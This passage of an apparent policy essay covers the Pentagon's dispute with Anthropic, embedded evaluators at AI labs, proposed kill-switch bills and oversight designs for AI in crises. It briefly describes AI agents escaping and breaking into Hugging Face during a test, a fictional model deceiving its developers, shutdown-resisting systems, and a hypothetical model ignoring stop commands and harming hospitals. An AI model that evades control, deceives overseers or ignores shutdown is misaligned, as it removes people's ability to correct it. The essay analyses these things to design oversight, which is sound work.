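She also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards meant to prevent a mistaken designation. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating the contract. The statute required letters to congressional committees explaining which less intrusive measures officials had considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for more. These modest oversight mechanisms had no effect until the company sued.

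On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as one reason for the higher risk. The ban on contractors went far beyond the Pentagon's own systems, and the government admitted that no statute authorised it. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, since it could easily have corrected the misunderstanding about access to its models.

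But Lin found that Anthropic had not proved its claim that the president exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to drop its products.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an operation abroad. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would work when needed.

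Judge Lin had discussed similar incidents and given them much less weight. In one, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned a military use in a conversation with a software supplier, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Neither incident looks like sabotage, but both could worry a commander, who needs to know beforehand whether a tool will refuse a request.

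The main statutory question is whether a supplier can "manipulate" a product by building in limits that it openly announces. The phrase "any person" favours the government because that person need not be an enemy, but the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", favour Anthropic. If training a model to refuse some requests counts as manipulation, an agency could probably exclude any major AI developer, because they all do this. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is a reasonable technical worry, but it also applies to Anthropic's competitors.

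The majority considered largely the same events as Lin but rejected the speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused its terms, so the majority concluded that it was responding to the failed negotiation rather than punishing speech.

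Amodei refused the contract and criticised publicly in the same statement, on 26 February, so timing cannot settle this argument. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, and in it he gives both the contract terms and the company's behaviour in the press as reasons. This is hard to reconcile with the majority's finding that speech played no part. But the memorandum also suggests the Pentagon might have excluded a company that refused quietly, though perhaps without the insults or the ban on contractors.

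The majority held that prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough to make the process fair. The government's claim of urgency seems inconsistent with the six months it allowed for removing Claude. The government could respond that new purchases had to stop immediately, while software already built into military systems takes time to replace.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. Four judges, including Henderson and Lin, have ruled on whether Hegseth had the statutory power he claimed. They split two to two, although Lin was interpreting a different law.

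Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence for that forecast unless we also know how often the court let such rulings stand.

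In the meantime, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but Lin's judgment against the wider ban remains in effect.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The best argument for the Pentagon is that the use of military force should be under democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a type of weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If every supplier set its own rules for military use, a commander would have to work out which company's policy applied before using each tool. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic had once suggested the Pentagon could phone to ask for an exception. This would work poorly in a battle, even if the company always answered immediately.

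In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business.

Anthropic's best argument starts from that same freedom. It told the Pentagon what it would not sell and why, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Amodei also acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Losing the contract is a normal result of such a disagreement, but a national security label and a government-wide ban are much heavier penalties. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)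 that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

These arguments conflict less than they appear to. Officials can be right to insist on deciding how the military uses AI even if a company should be able to decline without punishment. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The dispute is over what else it may do to a company it has rejected.

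The penalty could also make developers less open about safety. A developer usually knows more than its customers about where a model fails. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about those failures. If admitting that a model is unreliable can cost a company billions of dollars, its managers have a strong reason to say less to both evaluators and the military.

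### Why contract limits are not oversight

A supplier's contract terms are a weak substitute for an oversight body. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it could not tell whether anyone was breaking its rules. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could only complain or go to court. It also depended on the Pentagon for money. In a message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in a rival's Pentagon deal as "safety theater," and the government could switch to that rival within months.

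The dispute is therefore mainly evidence about contracts and courts. The contract limits lasted two years while the Pentagon accepted them, but only about a week once it made them a public test of loyalty. The courts worked better, because both gave reasoned decisions and one ruled against the government, but they acted too slowly to preserve the arrangement.

Outside support helped less than it had helped the auditors in Iraq or the investigators in Ukraine. Fifteen outside briefs backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They came from, among others, former military leaders, 149 former judges, employees of competing AI companies, Catholic theologians and Rozenshtein, the legal scholar who had analysed the DPA threat. But two life-tenured judges did not have to worry about losing votes, as legislators do, or foreign money, as governments do.

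### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators are closer to being real overseers, and they gained more access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. METR is less independent than those examiners, however, because it needs Anthropic's permission to stay and a bank cannot send its examiners away.

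Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

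That may be a good reason, since a faster race could be dangerous. But readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the strongest evidence for it, and Anthropic, the company under examination, decided what to hide. METR did disclose how much was missing. It also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, so the company evidently could not stop it from publishing an unwelcome opinion.

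Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR may have influenced that decision. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

About a month after the dispute over its dismissal of three safety researchers, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay could make a finding useless in a war that lasts a few weeks.

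| Test | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | If the government classified the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within an agreed scope | Only for people with clearance whom officials admit |
| Independence | No veto over reports, but the company controls access | Own reports, but the company controls access | Officials also control clearances |
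| Reporting | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions and possible delays | Only to cleared recipients |
| Effect | Depends on the company and public pressure | Depends on the company and public pressure | Depends on the company and officials |

Both arrangements give evaluators better access than most outside testing does. They are weakest on independence, because no statute protects the evaluators' place inside the company. Reporting is good by the standards of private companies, but METR's redacted assessment suggests that it can fail for the most sensitive findings even in peacetime.

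### What a classification order would do

In general, American officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or pays somebody to produce. They could classify a version of a model built for the military, the tests of that version and how soldiers use it, but not everything METR learns about a commercial model.

An order might change surprisingly little for military use, because embedded evaluators would have seen almost none of that use anyway. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so an evaluator working through Anthropic cannot see them either. METR could test the model before delivery, but it would need an agreement with the Pentagon to check how the military used the model afterwards.

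An order covering the model itself would do much more damage. Evaluators without clearance would lose access to it, as would most of the company's own employees. Anthropic's clearance to work on top secret projects took 18 months of vetting. An evaluation group starting from nothing might get clearance faster, but a process anywhere near that long would outlast many wars. Anthropic's evaluators could still examine its commercial models and publish reports on them, so the arrangement would appear to outsiders to be working even though it no longer covered the most important system.

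OpenAI's agreements would be easier to narrow, because they already define what each assessor may examine. The company could leave a military project out of scope without cancelling an agreement. METR's staff would more easily notice a new restriction at Anthropic, where access is broader. If secrecy rules allowed, METR could report that it had lost access without describing the project, as it did with the redactions.

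Section 4713 might also affect evaluators even when nothing is classified. Because the statute covers "any person", an agency could argue that outsiders with deep access to a model create a risk, and tell the supplier to remove them as a less intrusive measure than excluding the model. No agency appears to have tried this, but the September ruling makes it easier to imagine. A developer that had just seen Anthropic lose its Pentagon business might agree without contesting it.

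### How far one year's evidence goes

The evidence from 2026 comes from one country under one administration, and the dispute centred on one company. Anthropic was unusually willing to argue in public and could afford two lawsuits at once. A small developer might have accepted the terms on 27 February without telling anyone. Such cases would leave no court record, so the public record probably makes resistance look more common than it is.

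The dispute also had causes largely unrelated to the war. Hegseth issued his memorandum in January, and the president's post called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Another administration might have handled the same disagreement through ordinary procurement. The April order is the best evidence of a wartime effect, because the judges said the conflict had influenced them. It is unclear whether the war affected the September ruling, which rested on the statute and on the Pentagon's doubts about Claude.

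There is even less evidence about evaluators. METR's new access at Anthropic became public in October and OpenAI's agreements in November, months after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. No government has yet ordered either company to shut its evaluators out. The evaluators' first reports show how much a developer will let invited outsiders publish, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from one of those reports without a government order.

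## Designs for AI oversight that could last through a crisis

METR's staff work inside Anthropic because the company lets them, and no law determines what would happen to them in an emergency. Congress could write such a law before or during a crisis. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study of how the US government might run its own AI programme, argues that the checks have to come first. Otherwise a small group could gain control of a very powerful system before anyone could restrain it. The paper also says that checks slow a secret project and increase the risk of leaks.

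### Appointment, dismissal and money

The simplest design is a statute that creates an AI evaluation office and lets the president dismiss its head only for cause, such as neglect or misconduct. The reactor safety advisers became harder to ignore once Congress had put them in a statute, which supports this design. But when President Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025, a court found that he had broken the law and still did not reinstate them. A better statute would have the office's own deputy take over automatically after a dismissal, so the president could not choose a more agreeable acting head.

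Critics can reply that voters elect a president to run the executive branch, which is hard to do without the power to dismiss people. The Supreme Court showed some sympathy with this view in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), when it held that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal at will.

Congress could avoid the problem by putting the evaluators in its own branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. But under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so these evaluators could test and report but could not block a deployment. That limit seems acceptable, because overseers in past crises often lost access or the freedom to report, and few of them ever had a veto.

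Dividing control over appointments to an oversight body makes it harder for one official to capture that body. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve training runs at each new scale and certain internal uses of the resulting models.

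The precedent for the AI board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. The Department of Energy must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse would make the AI board's decisions binding and limit them as far as possible to technical safety, leaving strategy to others.

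Foreign experts help choose the leaders of Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, and the bureau regained its independence nine days after losing it. By contrast, the pandemic committee's first chair lost his post when the president removed him from another job that the post required him to hold. An AI evaluator who needs a security clearance could be removed in the same way, so no single agency should be able to withdraw the clearance.

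Two governments could jointly fund an evaluator and pay several years in advance, so that neither could cut off its funding during a war. Either government could still deny the other's staff access to its secrets.

Shared control can also leave seats empty when the parties disagree. The board that hears US federal employees' appeals went five years without enough members to rule. Members could stay on after their terms end until successors arrive, but a president who liked them might then never nominate anyone else. The extra time would need a limit, perhaps a year.

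### Fast access to secret systems

Vetting can take longer than a war, so the government could keep a standing group of cleared evaluators, with secure computers and a legal right to examine any frontier model that an agency buys. If vetting one person took 18 months, as Anthropic's clearance did, an office that lost two of its ten evaluators a year would need about three candidates in vetting at any time (2 × 1.5) to replace them.

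The Justice Department lawyers who narrowed the NSA's secret surveillance could do so only after they gained access to its legal basis. But access does not guarantee scrutiny. Officials briefed seven legislators on the atomic bomb, and those legislators then helped hide it.

A clearance also gives the government power over the evaluator, because officials can revoke it, as they did Oppenheimer's. A statute could reduce that power by setting a minimum number of cleared evaluators and requiring officials to send Congress written reasons whenever they revoke a clearance. As a simpler protection, Harris and Harris suggest that overseers talk directly and constantly with a project's researchers, so that its leaders cannot filter what the overseers hear.

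Even cleared evaluators need time, and the law could give them 72 hours for a core set of tests to check, for example, whether the model stops on command and stays inside the network it was aimed at. The agency could then use the model in a limited role while the full evaluation continued. At the Lockland factory, taking apart three aircraft engines was enough to show that all three were unfit. The Fermi reactor's advisers, however, could not judge its safety because the evidence they needed did not yet exist. An AI model may likewise have faults that appear only after days of operation.

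The hardest choice is what happens when evaluators don't reach a decision by the deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an agency can withhold the model for 71 hours of a 72-hour review and deploy it an hour later. Counting it as refusal would let the evaluators block a deployment by working slowly. A fair rule would start the clock only when the evaluators have full access to the model. If they still missed the deadline, the agency could deploy the model under restrictions, provided a named official accepted the risk in writing.

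Officials may start to treat the short review as the normal one. The law could discourage this by withdrawing permission to use the model if the agency stops cooperating with the full evaluation.

### Secret findings with a release date

Evaluators who cannot publish their findings could file each report with a court on the day they finish it. The court would release the report on a fixed date, say two years later, unless a judge extended the secrecy.

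The surveillance programme gives some reason to think that a release date would change behaviour even before the release. Its managers began to cooperate with the NSA's inspector general after he told them that the secret would come out one day. But the inspectors general finished their full report on the programme in 2009, and it stayed secret until 2015. Someone other than the agency therefore needs to enforce the release date.

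Publication might also help an enemy defeat a system that is still in use. Evaluators could reduce this danger by writing each report in two parts. The technical details would stay sealed for longer, while the main finding, its date and the names of the officials who received it would become public. An enemy gains much less from learning that a model once failed a stop test than from learning how to make it fail.

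### Ending the powers and starting the inquiry

Legislators can put an expiry date on both an emergency power and the body that oversees it, but the overseer should expire later. If both end together, nobody is left to examine the last months, when officials may be hurrying to finish. The auditor for Iraq was well designed in this respect, because its closing date depended on how much of the money it audited the government had spent. An AI overseer could stay open until two years after an agency stops using the last model it deployed under emergency rules.

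To prevent endless renewals like those of the NSA's surveillance programme, the legislature should have to approve each extension, perhaps by a larger majority each time, as Ackerman proposes. A useful power might then lapse at a bad moment, which is a realistic worry because Congress has let the Defense Production Act lapse twice. A short automatic extension while legislators debate a renewal would help.

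Canada's inquiry into its 2022 emergency is the best argument for making inquiries automatic, because the law required it. India's inquiry into its 1975–77 emergency began only after the government lost an election. An inquiry into the use of AI would need records as well as witnesses, because a company can replace a model within weeks. The law should therefore require companies and agencies to keep the exact version they used, its logs and the evaluators' reports. The law should also start the inquiry after six months if the emergency hasn't ended.

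Starting an inquiry automatically does not ensure that it gets full access. Canada's inquiry never saw the legal advice that ministers had relied on. Officials who expect an inquiry may also write less down or become too cautious. The logs would partly make up for missing notes, since they record what the model did whether or not anyone kept minutes. The inquiry could reduce excessive caution by judging officials on what they knew at the time.

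These designs also need a trigger. The use of a listed power, such as a priority order for a frontier model or the waiver of a safety test, would be a better trigger than a declaration of emergency. The US government may never take over an AI company or announce a national project. It could instead gain control gradually through contracts, security rules, permanent liaisons inside companies, approval of large training runs and perhaps seats on company boards, and each step might look like ordinary regulation.

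### A body that emergency law cannot touch

Germany added emergency rules to its constitution, the Basic Law, in 1968. They apply in a "state of defence", when an armed attack on the country is under way or imminent. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a 48-member joint committee from both legislative chambers can pass laws in its place.

Article 115g forbids anyone to impair the status or work of the Federal Constitutional Court and its judges. The joint committee may change the law on the court only if the court agrees that the change is necessary to keep it working. Under Article 115h, a judge whose term would run out during the state of defence stays until six months after it ends, so the government cannot empty seats by waiting for terms to expire.

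A similar clause for AI would bar emergency orders from closing the evaluation office, cutting its funding or ending its access to models. In the United States, an ordinary statute could protect the office from the president but not from a later Congress. Stronger protection would need a constitutional amendment, which is hard to imagine for a technical office.

Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how well Article 115g, which protects its Constitutional Court, would work. The Truman Committee gives some support to the idea of an oversight body that the executive can't close, because War Department officials wanted to shut it down in 1941 and had no power to do so. India's Supreme Court kept its constitutional status but still gave up reviewing detentions, so protecting a court doesn't ensure that its judges will check the government.

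Entrenchment could also keep an office in place after its methods have gone out of date, which could happen quickly in AI. Legislators could entrench only the office's existence and its right to see and report, and leave its test methods to ordinary rules that are easier to change.

### Checks inside a government AI project

If a government built AI itself, it would be checking its own work, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adding a special inspector general with technical expertise and a separate team to estimate the risk at each stage. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but might have to justify the halt within an hour. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume.

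The idea resembles Toyota's practice of letting any worker on the production line stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, but the saboteur would soon have to persuade someone senior.

Staff could also raise less urgent concerns through a dissent channel. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AI project, someone else could present the objection to keep the employee anonymous. The atomic bomb project's health staff had no such channel and could report only to the people they were checking.

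For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US government system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department holds exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes. An AI project could run similar drills to test how fast its warnings travel. A drill for oversight should also have officials refuse an evaluator access, to see who notices and what they can do.

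*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes an oversight committee of company and government officials. They must decide whether to keep using a model that seems to be deceiving its developers. In one ending they continue, partly for fear of China, and in the other they slow down. The scenario illustrates a weakness in such a committee, because all its members belong to organisations that are trying to win the AI race. Both endings are invented, so they are not evidence of how a real committee would behave.

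### Who would check new shutdown powers

Some proposals would give the government new emergency powers over AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival House bill that also has sponsors from both parties, would give the Commerce Department a similar power.

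| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A listed incident has happened, such as a system resisting shutdown | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
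| First appeal | To the same secretary, within 48 hours | A hearing at the Commerce Department |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days | Federal trial court in Washington, after a final order |
| Report to Congress | Required, with no deadline | Within three days |

The Kill Switch bill has weak checks. The secretary has five days to answer an appeal, an appeal left unanswered counts as refused, and the order stays in force during the appeal. A company that defied an order for seven days could face fines of up to $140 million, at $20 million a day. One of the incidents the bill lists is a system hiding a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring mechanism, even if it hurt no one. An official who disliked a company might easily find such an incident.

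The bill may also miss some dangers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends.

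The FRONTIER Act has much better limits. The secretary must explain each order in writing, say what would end it and make a new finding before each renewal. At a hearing, the department has to show that the evidence supports the order. But apart from constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. A secretary could restrict a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, and no court would decide whether the facts had justified it. The same secretary also decides on renewals, which have no overall limit.

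Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside evaluators, who would refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The GAO would report each year on whether these evaluators were independent of the AI industry. The bill includes less about their independence from the government. An official appointed by the secretary would license them and could revoke their licences on certain grounds, some of which depend on judgement.

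Both bills mainly target companies and would do little to stop the government from using an unsafe model. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The Kill Switch bill has no such exclusion, but it would rely on the secretary of homeland security to shut down a system the Pentagon wanted, and both departments answer to the same president.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines broader legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would let the government block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

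Embedded evaluators could check the government as well as the companies, because they would know whether an order to stop training matched the technical facts. They could do this only if a statute protected their positions and let them report to Congress. Legislators would also have to decide who could grant exemptions from the waiting period. In a war the Pentagon would surely ask for one, and an official who could both block a company's training and exempt its rival would have great power over the industry.

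Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some suspicion is reasonable, since the head of one AI company is proposing rules for its competitors. Stanton (2026) thinks in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation may have a better chance when Democrats take over Congress in January, though the White House may still resist.

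### A 60-day crisis, run twice

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government attack American power grids. The president declares an emergency, and the Pentagon uses the Defense Production Act, assuming it is still in force, to order a new AI model that can disable the attackers' computers. Because of a fault that nobody knows about, the model ignores the command to stop once it has worked continuously for about six hours.

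| Day | With today's arrangements | With the designs in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Pentagon classifies the deployment and starts using the model. Evaluators without clearance cannot see the military version. | Cleared evaluators, who have already tested the commercial version, start a 72-hour review. |
| 4 | The model is in full use. | It passes the short stop test. The Pentagon uses it against a few targets while testing continues. |
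| 12 | Nobody outside the Pentagon and the company is testing it. | The evaluators find the fault. The Pentagon limits each operation to four hours while the company works on a repair. |
| 20 | The model ignores a stop command and disables hospital computers in a neutral country. | The repaired model is in full use. |
| 25 | The commerce secretary replaces the head of the federal testing centre, who had asked to see the model. | The secretary tries to do the same, but has no legal cause. |
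| 60 | The emergency ends. No law requires an inquiry into the model's use. | The emergency powers lapse. An inquiry opens with the logs and the sealed reports. |

Under today's arrangements, scrutiny would begin only after the damage and might take years. An engineer could complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, and the hospitals would certainly notice. Congress might hold hearings, particularly if the president's opponents controlled a committee.

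The discovery on day 12 could also protect people who use other models. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring companies to argue in writing, before releasing a model, that it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harms nobody, and the company would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could then investigate and make all relevant companies fix the same weakness. Ortega designed this scheme for publicly released models, so legislators would have to extend it to military versions.

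The second run favors the designs because the model had a fault and the evaluators found it before it hurt anyone. If the model had worked perfectly, the three-day wait would have done only harm. Suppose four more people die each day without the model, or 12 over the whole wait. Suppose also that a serious fault would kill 200 people, and that the review and the later tests together would catch it in time in 70% of cases. The wait is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above about 9% (12 ÷ (0.7 × 200)). Counting the deaths caused by limiting the model's use from day 4 would raise that threshold. For a model that the Pentagon had used safely for a year, officials might reasonably skip the wait and test while using it.

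### When durable oversight would do harm

Delaying a model can kill people, and protected evaluators may give those deaths too little weight. The public would blame them for passing a model that then failed, but would seldom blame them for deaths during a review. That gives evaluators a reason to be too careful, while the ministry that wants the model has a reason to hurry, so neither should make the final decision. The president, or another elected leader who is accountable for deaths from both failure and delay, should be able to override the evaluators.

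Rivals may not wait either. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese AI companies are serious contenders and that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American one. A three-day review would hardly affect a competition that lasts for years, though it could matter in a cyber conflict where the enemy changes its methods every day. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a harder case. If each generation of models takes six months to build, the wait would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half, and a rival that did not wait could soon catch up. Amodei hopes to reduce this danger by keeping chip export controls and seeking an agreement with China on AI safety, but neither is certain to work.

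The evaluators may also be wrong, as the federal office was when it banned the hospital checklist, and guaranteed funding could let them defend a mistake for years. That is a good reason not to give them a permanent veto.

An override would preserve most of the benefit. The president would sign it and send Congress the reasons within three days, in secret if necessary. The evaluators would keep their access and continue testing. They would still sometimes be overruled when they were right, and people could die as a result, but the president could not claim afterwards that nobody had warned of the danger.
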